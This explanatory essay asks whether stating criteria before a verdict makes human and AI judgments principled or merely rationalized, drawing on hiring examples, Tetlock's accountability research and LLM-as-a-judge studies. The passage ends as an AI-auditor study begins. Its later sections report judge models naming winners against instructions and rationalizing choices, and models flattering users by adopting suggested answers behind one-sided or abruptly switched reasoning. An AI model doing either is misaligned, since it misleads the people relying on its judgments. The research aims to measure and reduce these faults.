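# Does Stating Decision Criteria First Make AI Judgments More Principled or More Rationalized?

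## What it means to state criteria first

Stating criteria first means saying what will count in a decision, and how much, before giving the verdict. Hiring panels and examiners do this, and developers of AI systems now ask language models to do it when the models grade answers or rank job applicants. Stating the criteria may commit the judge to applying them. But it may have little effect if the judge already leans towards one verdict and picks criteria that justify it.

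Take a city that needs a police chief. The hiring panel scores two finalists out of ten on street experience and on education, and combines the scores as a weighted sum:

V = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is a candidate's score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Candidate A has spent a career on patrol, but candidate B has better degrees.

| | Street experience | Education | V with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | V with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
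|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Candidate B | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Both sets of weights are defensible, but they lead to different winners. If w is the weight on street experience, A's lead over B is 4w − 5(1 − w), or 9w − 5, so A wins when w is above 5/9 (about 0.56) and B wins when it is below. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the candidates can therefore choose the winner without misstating any score. This is possible only because each candidate is better at something. If B matched A on street experience and beat A on education, B would win under any positive weights.

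### Rationalization

A rationalization is a set of reasons that supports a verdict but did not produce it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, and tells herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling newspapers, and that last week's papers were wet anyway. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen a stranger keep the money.

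It can be reasonable to look for reasons after reaching a conclusion. Someone who reads that ice cream makers have found ice cream to prolong life may rightly assume the study is flawed and then look for the flaw. Dana's case is different, on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account, because her wish to keep the money made her favour the conclusion and lowered her standard for accepting reasons, but appears nowhere among those reasons. They suggest asking whether she would have held the belief without these particular reasons, and whether she would have found the reasons good enough without the preference. For the police panel, the first question is whether it would still want B if nobody had thought of education as a criterion. The second is whether a panel with no favourite would have given education a weight of 0.6.

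Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not treat the two questions as a definition, and the boundary of rationalization is blurred in a way that matters for hiring. In *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel considers experiments in which people's ranking of street experience against education shifted with the candidate's gender. Perhaps the participants went straight from "he is a man" to "he would make a good chief", and the ranking was, in her words, "just along for the ride". Perhaps they reached the belief through the stereotype and later based it on the qualifications. Or the stereotype may have changed how much weight they gave each qualification, and those weights then produced the verdict. In that last case the stated criteria are a real cause of the decision, so the narrow definition of rationalization does not cover it, even though the losing candidate is no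 better off. Psychologists use the term "constructed criteria" when a judge adjusts the criteria after seeing the case to suit a favourite.

### Language models as judges

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model cannot pick a token until the one before it exists, as Sebastian Raschka's explainer on *autoregressive text generation* points out. Each token therefore depends on the text before it, and later text cannot have influenced it.

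Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Because the reasoning comes first, it can shape the answer. But the original question is still in the input, so the model may answer from that directly and make little use of the reasoning. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that the stated reasons caused the answer, and measuring this requires separate experiments.

A judge model is a language model that evaluates something, usually another model's output. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the common forms of judgment as a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking, a choice among several options, and a written critique. Developers also use judge models to supply the reward signal for training other models, so a judge's bias can spread to those models.

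A rubric is the written list of criteria, often with a scoring scale, that the judge has to apply. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which presents a question and two answers, then tells the model to score both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, briefly justify each score and name a winner. A person wrote those criteria before the model saw the answers but didn't specify how to weight them. If one answer is more complete and the other more concise, the model has to decide how much each quality counts.

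Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show that stated criteria can fail to determine a winner. They compare two answers to a question about how to get to campus. The longer answer names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the shorter one picks a single option and stays within twelve words. The longer answer passes the first two of four criteria and fails the others, and the shorter answer does the reverse. If the first two criteria are weighted at 0.35 each and the other two at 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric permits both weightings, so a judge that names a winner without declaring a trade-off has added a value judgment of its own, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion".

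### Three tests

A principled verdict has to pass three tests, and they are separate: a judge can pass any one and fail the others.

The invariance test checks whether the weights stay the same when an irrelevant fact changes. If Michael becomes Michelle and the rest of the file is unchanged, education should count for as much as it did before. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) defines a version for judge models called "cue invariance". X is the texts under judgment, C is a cue that is no evidence of quality, such as a label saying who wrote a summary, and r is the judge's ranking. The judge is cue-invariant if Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and the measurable features of its explanation also stay the same. The definition includes the explanation because a misleading label can change it without changing the ranking. Failures can be subtle. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in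 Hiring* (2026), a language model put very little weight on gender and ethnicity overall, yet its scoring still varied with both. The test also depends on someone correctly deciding which facts are irrelevant.

The say-do test asks whether the verdict follows from the stated weights. If a panel declares a weight of 0.6 for street experience and then hires B, given the scores in the table, it decided by something other than its declared weights. Pan and colleagues ran a strict form of this test on six openly available models, which answered without a reasoning stage. They gave the models the exact result on each of five criteria, so the scores were beyond dispute. The models were told to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to declare every conflict undetermined. The instructions prohibited counting which answer won on more criteria.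 All six models handled every clear case correctly, but on the 1,345 conflicts they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 instances the model chose the same answer after the two answers' positions were swapped, and in all 577 it chose the one that won on more criteria.

Reasoning before the answer nearly eliminated that fault. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning did not make up for the lack of a rule on trade-offs in the rubric. When GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, was given the answers themselves and a rubric without one, it did not state the trade-off it made in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

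Constructed criteria easily pass the say-do test, and only the invariance test can expose them. For example, a panel that wants B, sets the weight on education at 0.6 and then computes V has followed its stated weights exactly.

The content test is whether the criteria are relevant and complete. A panel that decided in advance to hire the tallest candidate, measured everyone with the same ruler and appointed the winner would pass the other two tests but fail this one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write a judge model's verdict as the same weighted sum, with each xᵢ a yes or a no, and ask that the criteria be informative, comprehensive and non-redundant. Redundancy can change the winner. With equal weights on street experience and education, B beats A by 7.0 to 6.5. If street experience is split into "years on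 patrol" and "knowledge of high-crime districts", with A scoring 9 and B scoring 5 on both, and all three criteria are weighted equally, A wins by 7.3 to 6.3. The split raises the weight on street experience from half to two-thirds, even if nobody intended to change it.

### When the judge writes the criteria

Stating criteria first means stating them before the verdict, but the AI may already have seen the case. If it has, details of the case can influence the criteria.

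| Order | What can shape the criteria or reasons | What can shape the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, then case, then verdict | The task | The task, the criteria, the case |
| Case, then criteria, then verdict | The task, the case | The task, the case, the criteria |
| Verdict, then reasons | The task, the case, the verdict | The task, the case |

Pre-commitment means fixing the criteria before seeing the case, or at least before seeing the fact about it that could bias the judgment. If the candidates' files are not in a language model's input, they cannot affect the criteria it states, whereas a human panel that has already read the files cannot forget them. But committing to weights does not fix the scores. With the weight on street experience set at 0.6, a panel that wants B can still make B win by 7.2 to 7.0 by scoring B's street experience 6 instead of 5.

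When the verdict comes first, the written reasons cannot have produced it. They may still describe accurately what did.

Many prompts that seem to make a model commit to criteria in advance show it the case first. A single added line can do this. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) includes two prompts for writing a rubric, both asking for weighted yes-or-no questions that begin "Does the response", but one also supplies a sample response "for reference only". DeepSeek's judge, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), goes further by writing its own "principles" for each comparison from the question and the answers it is about to score.

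In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) built training data for EvalPlanner, a judge from Meta, by having a model write evaluation plans from the instruction alone. They withheld the answers so that the plan would only set out how to evaluate a response. The trained judge, however, receives both answers before it writes its plan. In their worked example, the instruction is to extract a pub's name and type from a short text. Answer A adds the location and price range, and answer B does not. The plan includes a step that checks for extra information, and the judge prefers B. The instruction alone would justify that step, since it requests only two attributes. But the judge might also have included the step because it had seen the extra information in answer A. The plan's text would be the same in either case, so a reader cannot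 tell from it why the step was included.

### Right for bad reasons, wrong for good ones

A verdict can be correct without being principled. A judge choosing between only two answers will often be right even if it goes by length or polish, and it can then write criteria to match its choice. Schwitzgebel and Ellis similarly allow that people who habitually rationalize sometimes arrive at reasons that would have convinced an impartial thinker.

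Training can make an AI judge's final choices more accurate while making its judgments on individual criteria less accurate. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied judge models that receive two answers, write a rubric, compare the answers on each criterion and then choose. Rewarding the model only for the right final choice raised its accuracy from 72.75% to 74.93%. But the share of correct judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, and a measure of consistency in the evaluation process, checked against references built from human feedback, fell from 30.18 to 27.43. Chen and colleagues read this as rationalization. The figures fit that reading but don't prove it, since a model that had merely become worse at judging single criteria would produce the same pattern. When they also rewarded sound judgments on each criterion and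 guided the writing of the rubric, all three figures, including final accuracy, rose above their starting points.

The opposite failure is to apply a flawed rubric faithfully, which can lead even an unbiased judge to pass a bad answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two examples: a rubric that omits an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked, and a rubric worded so loosely that an incorrect answer satisfies it.

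Criteria written before seeing any answers seem especially prone to this. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult paired answers. It picked the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% with a rubric it had written after reading sample answers. The samples were new answers generated by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a judge can apparently learn what good and bad answers look like without first seeing the two it must choose between. With Llama 3.1-405B as the judge, accuracy fell from 57.4% with no rubric to 41.5% with a rubric written from the question alone, and reading samples first recovered most of that loss, bringing it to 56.0%, but gave no gain over using no rubric.

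## How having to justify a decision changes human judgment

People who state criteria for a decision usually also have to explain the decision to someone. A police panel may have to answer to a mayor, a union or the losing candidate. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone else. Accountability can make people think harder, but it can also lead them to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

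### Three responses to an audience

The best-known account of these effects comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than necessary. How they seek that approval depends on whether they know their audience's views and have already taken a position.

When people have to justify a decision, know their audience's view and have not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt that view, much as a sycophantic language model does. Some people adopt it only for show. In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and then move back once the audience has gone. Others change their view without noticing.

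People who must justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know can't adopt those views. They may instead look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before a critic does, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

People who have already committed themselves risk looking weak if they back down, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering, and it is the most direct way accountability leads to rationalization.

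People can combine these responses, and there are others. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, 2000) considers people who pass the decision to someone else, put it off or leave the situation, as well as people who work out complex compromises.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested the three main responses to accountability in one experiment. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some participants answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with a partner whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after marking their attitudes on a scale. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

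Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A response that only condemned the death penalty as barbaric scored 1. A response that set disgust at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and higher scores required the writer to connect such considerations. The attitude scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal attitudes.

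| Audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, attitude marked first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, attitude marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The unknown audience raised the complexity of people's thinking from 1.56 to 2.05 if they wrote first, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 if they had already marked an attitude. Marking an attitude anonymously made no significant difference, so people's thinking became simpler only when they had both committed to an attitude and had an audience. The improvement among people who wrote first was modest, because an average of 2.05 is still short of plainly acknowledging two sides.

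Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift their attitudes towards a known audience's views whether or not they had time to think. But only those who wrote their thoughts first shifted, and the shift was smaller after controlling statistically for those thoughts. The researchers concluded that people had tried to see the issue as the audience would and had taken on some of that perspective. This casts some doubt on the idea that giving reasons first ensures an honest verdict, because here writing the reasons first made it easier for the audience's views to affect it. The reasons also seem to have helped produce the attitude, so they were not rationalizations in the narrow sense.

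### First impressions and irrelevant facts

When people take in evidence one item at a time, they often give too much weight to the early items, which psychologists call a primacy effect. In 1983 Tetlock used evidence from a murder trial to test whether accountability reduces this effect. Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989) reports that accountability eliminated it and improved people's memory of the evidence. But according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early theory, accountability helped people only if they knew about it before they saw the evidence. People told afterwards had presumably already formed an impression.

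In other experiments, accountability reduced overconfidence and made people less likely to attribute someone's behaviour to personality while ignoring the circumstances. In all these tasks, people went wrong by considering too little information. Tetlock and Boettger wanted to know how accountability would affect judgment when the mistake was considering too much.

In one experiment, 160 students read a description of another student, Robert, and predicted his grade average. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts that at least 80% of people in a pretest had judged useless for predicting grades, for example that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Students in the accountable group expected a taped interview about the information they had used. The instructions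 told everyone that the information might not be useful and that they could predict the Berkeley average, about 3.0.

The irrelevant facts pulled predictions towards the average, and accountability made this much worse. The distance between the prediction and 3.0 fell by 45% among anonymous students (from 0.58 to 0.32 grade points) and by 82% among accountable students (from 0.62 to 0.11). Each distance is based on only 20 people, but a second task, about whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

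Caution alone does not explain the accountable students' predictions. When they knew only the hours of study, their predictions were no more moderate than anyone else's, and when additional facts did point the same way, their predictions were more extreme. Their notes suggest that they tried to use every fact they were given. One student took the two-month relationship as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another decided that Robert's cheerfulness showed he was superficial. They turned facts with no bearing on grades into criteria and gave a plausible reason for each. Such a judgment fails the content test, even if the judge applies the criteria sincerely.

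Tetlock and Boettger partly defend the students, arguing that people rarely mention completely irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so the students could reasonably assume that the researchers had included these facts for a purpose. That would make the result partly a product of the experiment, although someone reading a hiring file that lists hobbies might well make the same assumption.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

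People who don't know their audience's views can still look for an option that almost anyone would accept. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) studied this using products that were each better on one attribute and worse on another. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75, so the better choice depended on how much weight the buyer gave to price and to quality.

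Now add a third beer that costs $3.10 and is also rated 75. It is a worse buy than the $2.80 beer, and it has no bearing on whether ten points of quality are worth 90 cents. But anyone who picks the $2.80 beer can now justify the choice by saying that it clearly beats another beer on the list. The $2.80 beer becomes more popular as a result, which psychologists call the attraction effect, or decoy effect.

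In the main study, 372 students rated the importance of each attribute and then made their choices. Some chose in confidence, while the others put their names on the questionnaire and expected the class to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for a justification. Among students choosing in confidence, 67% took the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% when a different decoy favoured the cheaper beer, a difference of 10 percentage points. Among students who expected to justify themselves, the shares were 87% and 53%, a difference of 34 points. Across the beers and cars that Simonson tested, the decoys' effect was on average 17 points larger when students expected to justify their choices.

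The importance ratings did not prevent the decoy effect. After controlling for the weights each student had just stated, Simonson found that beating a decoy multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 3.2 (e^1.17), and expecting to justify the choice multiplied them by a further 1.6 (e^0.44). However, every student gave ratings and none were asked to apply them, so the study doesn't show whether stating the weights weakened the decoys' effect.

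In a smaller study, graduate students thought aloud as they chose. One had rated distance 10 and variety 4 before choosing a supermarket. The student first picked the closest supermarket, then switched to a more distant one with the most variety after noticing that it beat a third supermarket on both variety and distance.

Simonson also predicted that people who had to justify their choices would choose compromises more often. Options were chosen about 17.5 percentage points more often, on average, when they were in the middle of the range on offer, but the evidence that having to justify a choice strengthens this effect is mixed. The increase was significant in a pilot with 147 students, but in the main study it was only 2.6 points and not significant. The prospect of justification seems to have made less impression at two of the three universities, and the predicted difference was significant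 at Simonson's own. That result is weak support, because it covers only part of the sample and the analysis was done after the prediction had failed in the full sample. When Simonson asked another 100 students how the class would react, they thought a middle option was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify.

### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that it is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought if people learn about it before forming an opinion, and if the audience:

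- has views that they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reach a judgment more than which judgment they reach;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Most of these conditions rule out a way of satisfying the audience that is easier than thinking carefully. People cannot copy the audience's view if they don't know it, and they cannot easily bluff someone who understands the subject. If the demand for an explanation seems illegitimate, they may resent it and make no effort.

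Everyday accountability often fails at least one condition. Employees usually know roughly what their managers want, and officials often have to explain decisions they have already announced, which makes bolstering likely. So in the interview with Beck, Tetlock spoke of "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability".

Accountability can worsen judgment even when the main conditions are met. The students who predicted Robert's grades learned about the interview before they saw any evidence and were not told what the interviewer thought, yet their predictions got worse. More thought helps if the error comes from thinking too little, but it does not show people which facts matter, and it may lead them to a bad option that is easy to defend. Accountability has mixed effects well beyond these experiments. A chapter from the US National Academies lists better-calibrated probability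 estimates among the benefits and a greater commitment to failing investments among the harms. Hall (2015) adds increased age stereotyping to the harms.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Stating criteria first fits process accountability because others can then check whether the decision followed those criteria.

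Laboratory research has mostly found that people judge better when they must justify how they made a decision (process accountability) than when they must answer for its results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in failing projects, better at judging probabilities and more thorough in their search for information. One explanation is that answering for results they cannot fully control puts people under stress, which makes their thinking more rigid. Another is that a demand for good results gives people no guidance on how to achieve them.

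The same review describes exceptions, two of which bear directly on criteria. Slaughter, Bagger and Li found that people who had to justify their procedure could change their weights rapidly and become susceptible to decoys. Process accountability had encouraged the kind of adjustment that stated criteria are supposed to prevent. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found that people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow a decision rule that the experimenters had explained to them. In experiments by de Langhe and colleagues, outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required judging several features as a whole.

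Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparison was fair. Experimenters usually told people that they would have to explain their procedure, but not what a good procedure was. People therefore didn't know the audience's standards, and this uncertainty encourages self-criticism. In an organization, people often know the approved procedure, so the easy response is to follow it even if it is poor and to say afterwards that they did. The experiments may also have made process accountability more pleasant, since being interviewed about one's reasoning can feel more respectful than being compared with the right answer.

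Which of the two systems people prefer may depend on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which American liberals tended to want outcome accountability for companies' hiring managers, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. The researchers then told participants that the managers or teachers had manipulated the numbers. Liberals blamed the system when teachers had cheated but saw cheating by hiring managers as a reason for tighter control, and conservatives did the reverse.

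Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process accountability with outcome accountability over ten months, with more than a thousand forecasters. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Both groups received the same guidelines, which included checking how often similar events had happened before. Forecasters under process accountability were judged on how they used the guidelines, while those under outcome accountability were judged only on their accuracy.

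Both groups forecast better than people who were not accountable, but the forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate, and their lead grew over time. Those held accountable for process shared explanations that were more useful to other people. A mixed system was more accurate than process accountability alone and better for sharing knowledge than outcome accountability alone.

Requiring people to follow guidelines may therefore make their judgments less accurate than letting them depart from the same guidelines. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could always blame such a result on guidelines that were too vague or unsuited to the task. The result also depends on there being a right answer, such as whether a forecast came true. A hiring panel never learns how the rejected candidate would have done. If the panel is held accountable for an outcome, that outcome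 may be one someone wanted in advance.

### Fair selection or group targets

Process accountability had improved judgments in an earlier hiring experiment, in which Brtek and Motowidlo asked people to rate answers from 30 taped interviews. Those who expected to justify their procedure gave ratings that agreed better with supervisors' ratings of the interviewees' performance, while those who expected their ratings to be compared with experts' did worse. Self, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, wanted a comparison closer to the choice employers face between holding managers accountable for selecting fairly and holding them accountable for which groups they select.

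In the experiment, 297 business students played the role of a human resources manager and sorted 75 applicants into seven categories, from "definitely interview" to "definitely not interview". Each file gave a name, a photograph, years of experience, and scores for technical skill and teamwork. The students decided for themselves how much each qualification should count.

Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to explain their process to an experimenter who would check that they had judged every candidate consistently and fairly. A third group expected to justify its decisions to an experimenter who would compare the proportion of women and minorities among those it chose to interview with their 60% share of the applicants. The last two groups were told that the experimenter suspected discrimination was still a serious problem. In one version of the applicant pool, all demographic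 groups were equally qualified on average, while in the other, men and white applicants had somewhat better scores.

In each pool, Self and colleagues compared white men with equally qualified white women, black women and black men, making six comparisons. None showed a significant preference when students were accountable for fair selection, but five showed a significant preference for the women or black applicants when students were accountable for group numbers. Students accountable for fair selection also put somewhat better-qualified people in the "very likely to interview" category. Students accountable for group numbers felt less trusted than anonymous students (4.76 versus 5.06 on a seven-point scale).

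This is good evidence that a group target changes how people treat equally qualified applicants. It is much weaker evidence that accountability for fair selection removes discrimination against women or black applicants, because the students showed little sign of such discrimination to begin with. In the equally qualified pool, women received slightly better ratings than men. The choice of weights matters for applicants who were good at one skill and poor at the other, and among these, black applicants did better than white applicants with the same scores.

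Conformity could explain both results, because one audience wanted consistent treatment, the other wanted to see certain numbers, and the students gave each what it wanted. Self and colleagues argue that accountability for fair selection makes people weigh qualifications more carefully, but it is impossible to tell from the students' ratings alone whether they thought more carefully or just complied with a fair-minded audience.

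### Accountability in advertising agencies

Brown's 1999 experiment, *Do the Right Thing*, used professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Unlike students in an experiment, professionals can have careers that depend on what their audience thinks. Participants first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experiment varied how informative the research was and whether participants expected to have to justify their predictions. A statistical model then used what people did to estimate how much weight each person had given to the research and to private judgment (their "revealed weights").

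Accountability widened the differences between departments. Research and account staff, whose supervisors favour quantitative analysis, gave the research more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose department values empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Both groups conformed by choosing criteria that their own departments valued. Each could give reasons that its colleagues would respect, but this would make it harder for the agency as a whole to agree.

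Accountability also helped by making the advertising staff rely more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide. The students who tried to predict Robert's grades from his cheerfulness had not distinguished useful information from useless in this way, perhaps because they lacked professional experience. However, accountability made the staff more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made the students slightly less confident.

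### Accountability is not pre-commitment

Accountability means having to answer for a decision, and pre-commitment means fixing the criteria before seeing the cases. A panel can have either without the other. It could write down how much each criterion counts before opening the files and never have to explain the result. Or, like the students who sorted job applicants, it could expect close questioning and still be free to set the weights after reading every file.

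Expecting to justify a decision is easy to confuse with setting criteria in advance because timing matters for both. In the murder trial experiment, accountability helped only people who knew about it before they saw the evidence, but knowing about an audience in advance doesn't commit anyone to particular criteria. In Simonson's main study, people stated weights before they saw the options, and expecting to justify their choices still made the decoys more effective.

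Fixing the weights early stops people from adjusting them later to suit a favourite option. Accountability leaves people free to adjust the weights but changes how they use that freedom. They may criticize their own weighting, or shift it towards what their department approves of, as the advertising staff did.

It is hard to predict what happens when a panel must both commit to criteria in advance and justify its decisions. A panel that has published its weights cannot quietly abandon them, so accountability could help enforce the commitment. But publishing weights also means taking a position, and people tend to defend positions they have to answer for, so the panel might keep defending weights that turn out to be badly chosen.

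If an employer tells a panel to agree on its criteria in advance and to explain its decision, and the panel's decisions improve, the employer cannot tell which instruction was responsible. To separate the effects, a study needs at least four groups: one that only fixes its criteria in advance, one that only expects to justify its decision, one that does both and one that does neither.

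## How an expected audience changes a language model's answers

Tetlock's account of accountability starts from people's wish for approval. Language models have no career or reputation to protect, but many shift their answers towards what a user seems to want. This tendency, known as sycophancy, looks much like people adopting the views of an audience whose opinions they know. If the resemblance goes further, a model that has to justify itself to an audience with unknown views should become more self-critical, and a model that has already answered should defend its answer instead of reconsidering it.

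### What could stand in for accountability

Training may be one reason a model's answers change with its expected audience. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings, which makes them more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that this training can reward agreement, because people tend to favour it. A model may keep agreeing with users after deployment, even though it gains nothing by pleasing a particular user.

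Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single approval score confuses two faults, which are giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence. Let Q be a question, C the evidence supplied with it, and P some pressure that adds no evidence, such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me". A model with answer probabilities π resists pressure if

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

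This is the invariance test again, with pressure as the irrelevant fact. But a model could pass it by ignoring everything in the prompt, so Mohsin and colleagues also require the answer to change when opposite evidence replaces C. They retrained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. Sycophancy fell, by up to 17 percentage points on an outside test with kinds of pressure that the training had not included. This result makes it more plausible that rewards helped create sycophancy in the first place.

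The other candidate is a cue in the prompt, such as a user stating an opinion, citing an expert or telling the model whom it reports to. Most experiments vary these cues because editing a prompt is far easier than retraining a model.

### Reasoning before answering

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether reasoning protects a model from such cues or helps it justify giving in to them. The study gave six models about 3,000 questions with right answers, many of them in mathematics, and about 3,000 without, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Each question came in three versions. One was neutral, one added that the user thought a particular answer was right but was curious what the model thought, and one added that a Stanford professor had suggested that answer. The suggested answer always differed from the model's original answer and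 from the right answer, if there was one. The models answered each version once directly and once after thinking step by step.

The table shows how often each model adopted the suggestion, first when it answered directly and then when it reasoned. The middle columns cover questions the model had originally answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, excludes cases where a model switched to a third answer.

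| Model | Right answer exists, user's suggestion | Right answer exists, professor's suggestion | No right answer, user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% | 14% → 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% | 32% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% | 40% → 38% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% | 27% → 13% |
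| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% | 41% → 20% |

On questions with a right answer, reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, often by more than half, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. Some of the improvement may be instability. Llama moved to a third answer in 31% to 37% of cases when it reasoned, compared with 4% to 5% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues regard these moves as independent thinking, but reasoning has helped little if the model drops a correct answer for a different wrong one.

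Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy. On questions without a right answer, however, reasoning made three models more likely to adopt a suggestion from the user and barely changed the rate in a fourth. These questions are the closest match to the political issues in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, where people shifted towards the audience only if they wrote down their thoughts first. The match is imperfect because the baseline was the model's answer to the neutral question without reasoning. With only two options, a model that changed its answer because it had reasoned would look as if it had followed the user.

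The study also examined how models reasoned when they adopted the user's suggestion. Three doctoral students read 200 samples from the openly available models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) to identify typical faults, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest. On questions with a right answer, the most common fault was that the model abruptly switched to the suggestion in the final line, after reasoning that supported another answer or none. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact. In one algebra problem, Qwen calculated an answer of 2, which was not among the options, and then chose the user's suggestion of 12.5.

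On questions without a right answer, the reasoning was usually one-sided, which is harder to notice. In one dilemma, a novelist felt guilty about enjoying the torture scenes he was writing, and the user thought he should stop. Qwen considered ethics, mental health, creative integrity, the effect on readers and professional responsibility, found something against the scenes under every heading, and agreed with the user. The headings look like a fair list of criteria, so a reader who saw only them would have little reason to suspect the user's influence.

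The labels don't prove that the models made these mistakes in order to agree with the suggested answer. GPT-4o checked for the faults only in reasoning that ended at that answer, so their rate under a neutral prompt is unknown, and small models make many algebra errors even without a suggestion. When a model adopted the suggestion in a direct answer but rejected it after reasoning, the reasoning most often did not mention the suggestion.

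Feng and colleagues then used a "tuned lens", a trained tool that estimates from a model's internal state which answer it favours. In the three open models, the instruction to think step by step weakened the preference for the suggested answer before the model had written anything. The preference then kept changing during the reasoning, growing stronger in some cases and weaker in others. So the reasoning was not always a justification for an answer that was already fixed. However, the researchers had grouped the cases by their final answers, which guarantees that the groups' preferences differ by the end.

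### Pressure on an AI auditor

The models in that study are old. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, November 2026) tested nine current models in a job where professional standards specify what should count. Each model acted as an assistant to a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated account balances for a fictional manufacturer.

In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management attributed the gap to two customers, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one of them, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. Across six such cases, the models reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 trials, and Wang analysed only those 371.

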